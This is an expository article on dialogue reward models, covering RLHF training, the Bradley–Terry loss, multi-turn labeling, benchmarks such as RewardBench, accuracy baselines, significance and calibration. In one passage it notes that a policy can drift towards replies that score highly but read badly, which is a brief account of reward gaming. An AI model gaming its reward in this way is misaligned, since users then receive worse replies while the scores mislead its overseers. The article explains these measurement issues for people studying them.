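# Reward models for dialogue: scoring whole conversations, measuring pairwise accuracy, and what a small gain is worth

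## What a dialogue reward model is and how it is trained

A dialogue reward model is a program that takes a conversation between a person and a chatbot and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like it. Some papers call it a preference model. Developers use the number to choose among possible replies, or to train the chatbot to write replies that score higher. The model substitutes for human judges, who are too slow and expensive to rate every reply the chatbot produces during training.

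### The RLHF loop

Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides into three stages. First, developers take a pretrained language model, which has learned to continue text from a very large corpus, and fine-tune it on examples of good replies. Second, the fine-tuned model writes several replies to the same prompt, people compare them, and the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Third, the developers adjust the chatbot so that its replies earn higher scores from the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the system being adjusted is called the policy, a term that helps here to distinguish the chatbot from the reward model, which is often a language model of the same family.

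In production, developers usually repeat these stages. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are most useful when the replies come from the current policy or a closely related one, and each round of training changes the policy. Meta, for example, collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

There are two common ways to use the scores. One is best-of-N selection, in which the policy generates N candidate replies, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring reply. The policy itself does not change. Each reply requires generating N times as much text, and in a conversation the selection can be repeated at every turn.

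Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In one popular algorithm, GRPO, the policy writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each reply's score and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes the replies with positive results more probable and the others less so. Over many prompts the policy drifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly. That is the purpose, but it is also a danger, because the reward model is only an approximation and some text that scores well reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy:

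$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt or the conversation so far, $y$ the reply, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the policy before this stage. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's probability under the new policy to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, averaged over replies sampled from the new policy. It is zero if the two policies are identical.

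The value of an accurate reward model depends a good deal on the weight $\beta$. The policy that maximises this expression multiplies each reply's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two replies start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.8, the higher-scoring reply ends up about 2.2 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and nearly 3,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) concludes that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy.

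### From a conversation to a number

A language model processes a conversation as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software first converts the list of messages into this form with a chat template, a fixed pattern that inserts special tokens to show who is speaking. In the format described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese family of open models, one marker precedes the user's text, another precedes the assistant's, and a third closes the assistant's response. In TRL, a widely used training library, the trainer applies the template automatically when the data are conversations, according to the *Reward Modeling* page of Hugging Face's manual.

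The network then turns every token into a hidden state, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model) that encodes the token in the light of what came before it. An ordinary language model would use these states to predict the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove the layer that does the predicting and put in its place a linear layer with a single output. *Reward Auditor* (2025) writes the whole operation in one line:

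$$r = \mathbf{W} \cdot \mathbf{h}_{\text{eos}}$$

where $\mathbf{h}_{\text{eos}}$ is the hidden state of the final, end-of-sequence token and $\mathbf{W}$ is a list of learned weights of the same length. Multiply each entry by its weight, add up, and the result is the score.

The score is computed from the final token because these networks process text from left to right. The state at each token depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last state depends on the entire conversation. The standard recipe, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, discards the outputs at all other tokens, both in training and afterwards. The conversation gets one score at its end and none after earlier turns, even though the network computes hidden states there too.

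The linear layer is a tiny part of the model, and training normally adjusts the network beneath it as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, with larger models generally performing better on unfamiliar material. Scoring takes little compute compared with writing a reply because it needs only a single pass through the network. Lambert reports that most practitioners train on the data only once, because a second pass invites overfitting.

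A reward model can score a whole conversation only if it fits in the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in, and reward models have often had small windows. What happens to a longer conversation depends on the software, but during training it is usually discarded. According to Hugging Face's manual, its trainer by default filters out anything longer than 1,024 tokens, counting prompt and reply together. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, set out to build a reward model for conversations of several turns and still dropped every conversation above 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. The training data therefore lacks the longest conversations, in which an early mistake has the most time to do harm.

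The other option is to cut the text to length. If the software removes the beginning, the model scores a reply without the request that prompted it. If it removes the end, it may remove the reply being judged, so two conversations that differ only there become identical inputs and get the same score. If a system neither cuts the text nor extends the window, long inputs get no score. *SWE-RM* (2025), on a reward model for software agents, describes correct but long solutions being left out of the selection for this reason, and reports a substantial improvement from enlarging the window from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens.

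However, a model can still judge long inputs poorly even when they fit in its context window. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji et al., 2025) tested four models that write their verdicts as text. One was right nearly every time on questions about documents of under 1,000 tokens, but at 4,000 tokens all four fell below 50%, the accuracy of guessing. Special training helped somewhat, raising one eight-billion-parameter model's average across the paper's tasks from 31.3 to 43.9, compared with 37.5 for random choice and 40.9 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The long inputs were mostly documents, not chats, so the exact threshold may not carry over to dialogue.

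### The Bradley–Terry loss

The network can now produce a number, but at first the number is arbitrary. Training has to connect it with what people prefer, and the link is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each item has a hidden strength $p > 0$ and that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

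Strengths must be positive, whereas the output of a linear layer can be any number, so one sets $p = e^{r}$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. To fit the model, developers look for the network weights that make the observed choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

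$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sums the procedure up as logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose the reward model gives one reply 1.2 and another 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model predicts that an annotator would choose the first reply 69% of the time. If the annotator does choose it, the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37, using the natural logarithm; otherwise it is $-\log 0.31$, or 1.17. If the model gave both replies the same score, the loss would be $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69, whichever reply the annotator chose.

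The size of the correction that follows is $1 - \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which here is 0.31 when the label agrees with the scores and 0.69 when it disagrees. The correction is largest when the scores contradict the label by a wide gap, which is why mislabeled pairs can do so much harm. With a gap of 4 points, a label that agrees with the scores contributes a loss of 0.02 and almost no correction, while a mistaken label contributes a loss of 4.02 and a correction close to its maximum of 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes the correction as largest when the two scores are close, but that is true only among pairs the model already ranks correctly.

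The formula uses less information than annotators often provide. Anthropic's early interface recorded preferences on an eight-point scale, but training used only which of the two replies was preferred. For Llama 2, Meta used some of the information about preference strength by subtracting a margin from the score difference, so that clear preferences required a larger gap between scores. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk. OpenAI's InstructGPT project had people rank four to nine replies per prompt. Nine replies make 36 pairs for the same prompt, and shuffling these pairs through the dataset as if they were independent caused overfitting. Lambert explains that OpenAI fixed this by keeping each prompt's pairs in one batch and averaging their losses.

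A reward model has to compress many influences into one score. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface in which the comparison took place. A single score also can't represent cyclic preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores will reproduce the pattern, and training produces a compromise.

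For dialogue, it matters more that the loss does not determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every possible reply to one prompt leaves the differences between those scores unchanged, and therefore the probabilities and losses too. The shift can be different for each prompt, and the model will still fit the training data equally well. A score of 1.2 for a reply about tax law and 0.4 for a reply about gardening therefore does not show that the first user was better served. In practice the network does give each prompt some offset, but this comes from the starting weights and chance variation in training, and the training comparisons provide no check on it.

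Some developers fix the offset by convention. TRL has an option, off by default, that penalises the square of the sum of the two scores, which pulls each pair towards an average of zero. The scores in the example would move from 1.2 and 0.4 towards 0.4 and −0.4, but the gap would stay the same and the new scores would carry no extra information. The offset is harmless in best-of-N, where all the candidates answer the same prompt, and in GRPO, where subtracting the group's mean removes it. It matters when someone compares scores from different conversations.

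### Three kinds of label

When the prompt is a conversation, the free offset limits what a reward model can learn about earlier turns. How much it limits this depends on the judgements people supply.

Most often they make a last-turn comparison: two conversations that are identical up to the final reply, and a choice between the two endings. Write $h$ for the shared history and split the score into a part that depends on the history alone and a part that depends on the reply in its context, $r(h,y) = c(h) + q(h,y)$. The difference between the two conversations is then

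$$r(h,y_1) - r(h,y_2) = q(h,y_1) - q(h,y_2),$$

and $c(h)$ has gone. The model can still learn to use the history. If a user mentions in the first message that she is a vegetarian, and one of two later replies recommends lamb, the comparison teaches that lamb is wrong after such a message. What it cannot teach is whether the history was any good. Had the assistant forgotten to ask how many guests were coming, both conversations would contain the omission, and the label would be silent about it.

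Annotators can instead compare replies at every turn, with the chat continuing each time from the chosen one. Training then treats each turn as a separate prompt, so every assistant message is at some point the last one in the conversation being scored. This spreads the judgements over the conversation, but annotators still judge each reply before seeing how it affects later turns. A clarifying question that seems tiresome at turn two will tend to lose that comparison, even if it would save the user ten minutes by turn six, and nobody revises the label afterwards.

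In a whole-conversation comparison, the two conversations can differ at every turn, so the earlier turns no longer cancel out. Suppose a conversation's score is the sum of the merits of its turns. For two five-turn conversations, a last-turn comparison then depends on one difference in merit, while a whole-conversation comparison depends on five. The single label therefore reflects all five turns, but it doesn't show which one decided the comparison. Separating their effects is only possible with many comparisons in which good and bad turns occur in different combinations. In mathematics, developers often avoid this problem with process reward models, which learn from a separate label on every step, but such labels are expensive. The user's messages also diverge between the two conversations, so a model may learn to reward signs of a cheerful user along with the conduct that made the user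 cheerful.

The remaining option is to train on absolute scores. The user or an annotator rates the finished conversation, say from 1 to 5, and developers fit the reward model by regression, minimising the squared difference between its output and the rating, $(r(C) - s)^2$. Comparisons leave the reward's offset free, but ratings fix it, so the scores of unrelated conversations can be compared. The rating also covers earlier turns, although again as a single number for the whole conversation. The weakness is that people use rating scales differently, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, and one person's 3 is another's 4. When an annotator chooses between two replies, their severity affects both and cancels out. In regression it becomes part of the target, and the model either treats it as noise or, worse, learns to predict it from something in the text.

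Public datasets contain few comparisons of whole conversations. Li and colleagues observe that the widely used collections consist mainly of single-turn pairs and of longer pairs that differ only at the end. They attribute this to the much greater time and attention annotators need to compare two long conversations than two replies, and they generate the missing pairs by simulation instead. Human preference data are expensive in any form. Lambert describes a contract of about half a million dollars as a small one, and writes that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them.

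The way people collect labels also favours judging single replies over whole conversations. In a live chat with two candidate replies, the conversation continues only from the winner, so there is no second conversation to compare it with. Some teams would also prefer that the person who judges a reply not be the one who wrote the prompt, to guard against flattery. Lambert points out that this rule makes conversations of several turns hard to run, because somebody has to answer in real time. One exception is *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, which has human judgements of both single turns and entire conversations.

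Short comparisons can still help a policy in long chats. *TurnWise* (2026) reports on a policy trained only on single-turn preferences, using direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its win rate on a multi-turn test rose from 10.0 to 37.4, and its shortfall against a comparable single-turn test narrowed from 13.9 points to 5.4. Adding multi-turn data then improved results at every turn. But the test uses a strong model's replies for the earlier assistant messages and scores only the policy's final reply. It therefore measures how well a policy answers late in a conversation, which is what last-turn comparisons can teach, but not how well the policy would have steered the conversation up to that point.

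### Reward models that write before they score

The main alternative to the scalar reward model described so far is the generative reward model, which keeps the language model's ability to write. It receives the conversation and two candidate replies, usually writes a critique of both, and ends with a verdict, A or B. Any capable language model can do this with a suitable prompt, and is then called an LLM judge, but developers can also train a model for the job. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares a version that reasons first with one that gives only the letter.

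Training typically rewards a verdict that matches the human label, and with only two possible answers, a model can be right for poor reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with ones that people had written for the same pairs. Among correct verdicts, 26% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from a smaller open model had a flawed critique. These percentages are rough, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did the matching, even for its own critiques, and the check on its reliability covered only 49 examples. The pattern is still plausible, since the same comparison found hardly any such cases in mathematics, where a wrong argument seldom leads to the right answer.

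Most training algorithms need a score rather than a verdict. One way to get a score is to have the judge compare each new reply with a reference reply from the same policy, and use the probability it assigns to the letter A. This works poorly after a written critique, because the critique has already settled the verdict and the probability is close to 0 or 1. Another way is to ask for a rating, but *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that generative judges often give several candidates the same rating. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead counts how many of its rivals each reply beats. This raised the trained policy's result on AlpacaEval2, a chat benchmark, from 35.8% to 41.3%, but it takes many more calls to a slower judge.

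It is still disputed whether scalar or generative reward models rank replies better. The *RRC* experiments trained one of each from the same three-billion-parameter base model on the same data. The generative model ranked replies clearly better, but most of its lead disappeared when the scores were used in reinforcement learning. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested existing models on long answers and found that scalar models did better overall, while generative models did better on reasoning. The two results are compatible if, as that benchmark's analysis suggests, existing generative models do worse partly because they lack relevant training data.

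Accounts from 2026 differ in emphasis on how common scalar and generative reward models are. In October, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* still presented the scalar Bradley–Terry model as the standard architecture, and Lambert calls it the most common. The *RRC* paper, from August, counts both kinds as mainstream and describes the field as moving towards the generative one. The scalar model is probably still the default, especially where a system needs many scores with little compute, but at least one large developer has abandoned it for tasks without a checkable answer. *DeepSeek-V4* replaced it with a generative model that uses written rubrics. The policy network itself acts as the judge, learning to write and evaluate replies in the same training run.

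## How pairwise accuracy is measured, and against which baselines

Scalar and generative reward models take the same basic test. Developers set aside pairs of replies or conversations that people have compared, keep them out of training, and count how often the reward model agrees with the people. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these held-out pairs in which the preferred item gets the higher score:

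$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[r(\text{chosen}_i) > r(\text{rejected}_i)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Only the order of the scores matters, so a pair that the model ranks correctly by 0.01 counts as much as one it ranks correctly by 5.

Under this formula, a tie counts as an error, which matters mainly for LLM judges that give ratings. If such a judge is right on 60 pairs, wrong on 20 and tied on 20, its accuracy is 60% when ties count as errors, 70% when each tie earns half a point, and 75% when the tester leaves them out.

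Annotators produce ties too. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, had each participant rate six statements, turned the ratings into 15 pairs and removed the pairs with equal ratings. Removing ties from a test set makes it easier, because it drops the pairs that people could not separate. A model that is right on 80% of the clear pairs would score 72.5% if a quarter of the test pairs were ties with arbitrary labels.

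### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first general benchmark for reward models. Each item is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected reply, so random guessing gets 50%. The four main sections (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) hold 2,985 pairs. Many pairs have a checkable reason for the label, such as a bug in the rejected code. A fifth section, Prior Sets, adds about 17,000 pairs from older preference datasets and counts half as much as each of the others, partly because its labels are noisy.

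The best score in the 2024 paper was 89.0, and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists a later model at 95.0. Scores this high leave little room to tell good models apart, so *RewardBench 2* made the task harder. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, each prompt comes with one right reply and three wrong ones, and the model succeeds only if it gives the right reply the highest score.

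When the right reply must outscore three others, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, because a random score is the highest of four in a quarter of cases. The chance would be 12.5% if the three comparisons were independent, but they all share the right reply's score. Guessing on pairs succeeds 50% of the time, so percentages from the two formats are not comparable. In *RM-OPD* (2026), one prompted judge gets 77.7% on the pairs of another benchmark, RMB, and 59.7% on its best-of-N version. Models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original, and some of that drop comes from the format alone.

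The sixth domain, Ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A model earns credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong larger than the spread among the right answers. Some users of the benchmark leave this domain out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits it and sets aside 500 other prompts for developing its method, so its "RewardBench 2" results cover 1,263 prompts.

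In the benchmark's published table, Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with eight billion parameters, leads with 84.1. The best general-purpose LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores 79.5. The hardest domain is precise instruction following, where even the leader scores only 66.3. These models date from 2025, and newer judges probably do better. A high score does not guarantee a better policy after training.

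Average accuracy also depends on how the domains are weighted. *RewardBench 2* weights its six domains equally, although they range from 102 to 495 prompts. On this average, Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Claude Opus 4 by 79.5 to 76.5. If every prompt counts equally instead, the published domain scores put Claude ahead by about 81.1 to 80.4, because it does better in the large factuality domain and much worse in the small one for precise instructions. An average over domains suits someone who cares about each skill equally, while an average over all pairs describes performance on a mix of requests like the one in the test set. Either is valid, but a comparison has to use the same one for both models.

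Neither benchmark does much to test how well models judge long conversations. The only multi-turn data in *RewardBench* are 6,192 last-turn comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. They make up one of the four equally weighted parts of Prior Sets, or less than 3% of the final score. *RewardBench 2* has no multi-turn domain, and Li and colleagues describe the standard reward-model benchmarks as single-turn. *TurnWise* found that chatbots' multi-turn skill is partly separate from their single-turn skill. If the same holds for the models that judge them, a leaderboard position is weak evidence of how well a model judges dialogue. *InterMT*, the text-and-image dataset, includes a benchmark for whole conversations, but it tests general models as judges.

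### Splitting the data by conversation

Test pairs have to come from conversations that contributed nothing to training. If annotators chose between two replies at each of five turns and a developer splits the pairs at random, the turn-three pair can land in the test set and the turn-four pair in the training set. The history of the turn-four pair contains the reply that won at turn three but not the one that lost, so a network that memorises its training text can recognise the winner. The user's next message may also reveal the winner, if it begins "Perfect, thanks". Even without these clues, the pairs share a topic and usually an annotator. This overlap raises the measured accuracy without improving accuracy on conversations with new users.

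The remedy is to put every pair from a conversation on the same side of the split, and preferably every conversation by the same user or from the same prompt. Bakker and colleagues went further by grouping their 2,922 political questions into 110 topics and withholding whole topics, so that a question about taxing junk food could not be in the test set while a near-copy was in the training set.

Leakage also happens between datasets. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, the developers of an earlier Skywork model removed 4,957 training pairs for their second release because the pairs overlapped with *RewardBench* prompts.

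### What to compare the accuracy with

An accuracy of 70% means little unless we know how accurate a simpler predictor is on the same pairs. The lowest baseline is chance, and a model that beats it by more than sampling error has learned something about preferences, though possibly something trivial.

A constant prediction, the same answer every time, does no better than chance on pairs if the replies are in random order. *Beyond Rubrics* shuffles them before a judge reads them. A constant prediction is a stronger baseline when each conversation has its own label. If 80% of users say they were satisfied, a program that always predicts satisfaction is right 80% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on satisfied and dissatisfied users, is only 50%. Replacing plain accuracy with balanced accuracy can also change which judge ranks first, as it does in *OSReward* (2026),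 a benchmark for judges of computer-use agents.

Always giving the same answer can also score well on more elaborate tests. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing Preference Representations* that pairwise accuracy does not show whether a model relied on correctness, length or something else. They instead froze reward models and trained a small classifier on the hidden states to predict each quality separately. On complexity, the classifiers for five different models all scored exactly 90.9%. The most likely explanation is that they always gave the most common label, in which case the score does not measure anything about the reward models.

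Always choosing the longer reply is a useful baseline, since both people and LLM judges often favour length. If the longer reply wins 60% of the pairs in a test set, a reward model that scores 62% may have learned little beyond a preference for length. One check is to measure accuracy only on pairs in which the preferred reply is shorter. *RM-Bench* (2024) includes a similar check by writing each right and wrong reply in several styles, from brief to long and heavily formatted. In its Hard condition, the wrong reply has the more impressive style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores in which one 27-billion-parameter model gets 88.9% on Easy but 42.1% on Hard, which is below chance, so style was outweighing content. The best model in the same table gets 93.5% on Hard and averages 96.0%, which shows that the bias is avoidable. For whole conversations, the number of turns should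 be checked as a possible source of bias, just as reply length is.

A prompted LLM judge needs no preference data, so when a reward model beats one, that suggests collecting the data was worthwhile. Many reward models from 2024 and earlier would have failed this test. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports results on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots. GPT-4o agreed with 67.7% of the votes, the older scalar models with between 59% and 64%, and a Qwen-based version of Skywork-Reward-V2 with 70.6%.

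The strength of this baseline depends on the judge and its prompt. *RewardBench 2* tried two kinds of prompt for each judge and kept the better result. A developer who tries only one may beat the baseline only because the prompt was bad. The source of the labels also matters. Raychev and colleagues raised a judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2% by training it, but the labels came from another reward model, which matched readers' votes on 79% of story pairs. The 83.2% therefore measures agreement with that reward model, and agreement with people could be lower.

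To find out whether new data helped, developers train the same starting model on other data and compare the scores. *RewardBench 2* reports this comparison for two preference collections, Tulu and Skywork. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 69.4 with the Tulu data, 70.5 with the Skywork data and 72.8 with both. Other starting models of similar size, trained on both collections, scored from 68.2 to 73.3, so a developer who changed both the data and the starting model could not tell which had produced the gain. The averages also hide large differences that offset each other. For one starting model, the Skywork data gave 22 points more than the Tulu data on staying on topic but 11 points less on factuality.

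Even a matched comparison can overstate the gain from a new method. Wang and colleagues replaced the usual linear layer with one that produces a distribution of scores, and report an average of 66.2 over six tests, against 62.3 for a scalar model trained on the same data. But they took the underlying network from an existing reward model, which scores 64.3 unaltered in the same table. The new version gains only 1.9 points over that model, compared with 3.9 over the scalar model, and it does worse than the existing model on *RM-Bench*.

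Another check, for models that receive extra information, is to withhold that information. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can use a profile of the user. Models without the profile still beat chance, because personal tastes partly overlap with general ones. The equivalent check for dialogue hides everything before the final reply and measures how far accuracy falls.

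The last baseline is agreement between humans. Wang and colleagues cite a figure of about 63% for Anthropic's dialogue data, and Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy in older test sets at 60% to 70% because annotators disagree. Agreement between two annotators is not quite the ceiling, however. Let a share $q$ of annotators take the majority's side on every pair. Two of them then agree with probability

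$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

which is 0.63 when $q$ is about 0.755. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would match 75.5% of individual labels. At the other extreme, everyone agrees on some pairs and splits evenly on the rest, and then no model can exceed 63%. The true ceiling lies between the two. A reward model at 68% on such data may be closer to the majority than a single annotator is, but that does not make it a better judge than people.

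How much annotators disagree depends on what they are asked. In MultiPref, a dataset with several judgements of each pair, Wang and colleagues found that annotators took opposite sides in 46% of cases when asked about overall preference, but agreed completely in 87% when asked about harmlessness. People also contradict their own earlier judgements, which limits how accurately one person's choices can be predicted. Bakker and colleagues had participants rate every statement twice and discarded the ratings of those who were too inconsistent.

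### When a gap is larger than chance

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. For a model that is right on 70% of 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.014,$$

or 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 67.2% to 72.8%. Subsets are much less certain. *RewardBench 2* has only 160 prompts on precise instructions, so a model scoring 40% there has a standard error of 3.9 points.

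Now let model A be right on 700 of the 1,000 pairs and model B on 720. Their confidence intervals overlap, but that does not settle the matter, because both models faced the same pairs. Pairs that both got right, or both got wrong, say nothing about which is better. If the models are equally good, each remaining pair is as likely to favour A as B. Write $b$ for the number that only A got right and $c$ for the number that only B got right. McNemar's test uses

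$$z = \frac{c-b}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

and by convention a value beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as more than chance. The same 20-pair lead can fall on either side of that line:

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models often disagree | 610 | 90 | 110 | 190 | 1.4 |
| Models rarely disagree | 680 | 20 | 40 | 260 | 2.6 |

In the first row, equally good models would produce a gap this large about 16% of the time, and the 95% interval for B's lead is roughly −0.8 to 4.8 points. In the second row, the probability is about 1% and the interval is roughly 0.5 to 3.5 points. Readers can't do this calculation if a paper publishes only the two accuracies. With as much disagreement as in the first row, a two-point lead would need about 1,900 pairs to reach the 1.96 threshold.

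These figures assume that pairs are independent, which is often untrue of dialogue data. Five pairs from one conversation share a topic and an annotator, so a model tends to get them right or wrong together. If 1,000 pairs come from 200 conversations and the correlation within a conversation is 0.2, the variance rises by a factor of $1 + 4 \times 0.2 = 1.8$, and the standard error rises from 1.4 points to 1.9. The usual correction is to resample whole conversations instead of pairs when computing the confidence interval. That interval still leaves out chance variation between training runs. *RewardBench 2*, for instance, reports the best of several runs for each combination in its data experiment, so some of the small gaps between combinations may be due to this variation.

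### Calibration and ROC AUC

Accuracy ignores how confident the model was. Under the Bradley–Terry model every score difference implies a probability, and a model is calibrated if those probabilities match what happens: among the pairs to which it gives 70%, the favoured item should win 70% of the time. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. One sorts the predictions into bins by probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps:

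$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{freq}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. If the model predicts 90% on a fifth of the pairs and is right on only 80% of them, that bin adds 2 points to the error.

Two models can have identical accuracy and very different calibration. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the order of any pair, but it turns a difference of 0.8 into 8. The implied probability that the higher-scored response is preferred then rises from 69% to 99.97%. In RLHF, this scaling has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so it pushes the policy much harder towards responses whose small advantage in score may be noise. Good calibration isn't enough either. If the responses in each pair are in random order, a model that assigns 50% to every pair is perfectly calibrated but can't identify the better response.

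Anthropic checked the calibration of its preference model in 2022, but most leaderboards still report only accuracy. Thies and colleagues computed calibration for the models on *RewardBench 2*, excluding the Ties subset, and found that the more accurate models were usually better calibrated. The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Developers can also use a model's confidence to decide which pairs to send to human annotators. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of helpfulness pairs on which their model was least certain, its accuracy rose from 80.8% on all the pairs to 88.1% on the rest.

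ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when each conversation has its own label, good or bad. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen good conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. An uninformative model, such as the constant prediction that reached 80% above, gets 0.5 regardless of the share of good conversations.

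AUC is a kind of pairwise accuracy in which the two replies can come from different prompts, so it is sensitive to the per-prompt offset that Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined. If the good and bad replies to one prompt score 5 and 4, and those to another score 1 and 0, the model ranks the replies correctly within each prompt. But the AUC is 0.75, because the good reply to the second prompt scores below the bad reply to the first, which leaves three of the four good–bad pairs ranked correctly. Finding the worst conversations in a chatbot's logs requires comparing scores across prompts, so AUC is more relevant to that task than pairwise accuracy within prompts.

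## What a few points of accuracy are worth: a worked calculation

Pairwise accuracy measures the reward model, but developers care about how well the chatbot performs. Suppose a reward model's measured accuracy rises from 60% to 62%, and a developer uses it for best-of-16 selection. Under common assumptions, this gain increases the benefit of selection by about a sixth. The result depends heavily on those assumptions, so each one appears below at the step that uses it.

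### From accuracy to correlation

Suppose that every reply has a true quality, meaning how much typical users would like it. Suppose also that quality and score are jointly normal among a policy's replies to the same prompt. Each then follows a bell curve, and average quality rises in a straight line with the score. Their correlation $r$ is 0 for a useless reward model and 1 for a perfect one. If the test pairs are random pairs of such replies, pairwise accuracy is

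$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

The model ranks two randomly drawn replies correctly if the difference in their scores has the same sign as the difference in their quality. These differences are also jointly normal with correlation $r$, so, up to a common scale, the score difference is $D$ and the quality difference is $rD + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$, where $D$ and $E$ are independent standard normals. The point $(D, E)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Both differences are positive for directions spanning an angle of $\pi/2 + \arcsin r$, so the probability of this is that angle divided by $2\pi$. Doubling it to include the case where both are negative gives the formula.

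Richard Greiner published this relation in 1909. Statisticians usually state it for Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely, which here is $2A - 1$. *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) gives it as $\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$, and *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023) proves it for all elliptical distributions, some of which have heavier tails than the normal. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) derives an equivalent result for reward models by treating the score as quality plus independent noise. The paper numerically solves an integral that reduces to the arcsine formula.

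Turned round, the formula gives the correlation that a given accuracy implies:

$$r = \sin\!\big(\pi(A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

An accuracy of 60% implies a correlation of 0.31, 70% implies 0.59, 80% implies 0.81 and 90% implies 0.95. A one-point gain in accuracy therefore raises the correlation more when accuracy is near 50% than when it is near 100%.

### From correlation to a better reply

In best-of-N, the developer keeps the candidate with the highest score. Measure score and quality in standard deviations from their means, and write a candidate's quality as $G = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$, where $P$ is its score and $Z$ is everything about its quality that the score misses. Selection looks only at $P$. The chosen candidate's $Z$ is therefore an ordinary draw with mean zero, and its expected quality is

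$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}] = r \cdot \mathbb{E}[\max(P_1, \dots, P_N)].$$

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proves this result and describes the correlation as the exchange rate between computing power and capability. The expected maximum of N standard normals is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. It grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so each doubling of N adds less than the one before.

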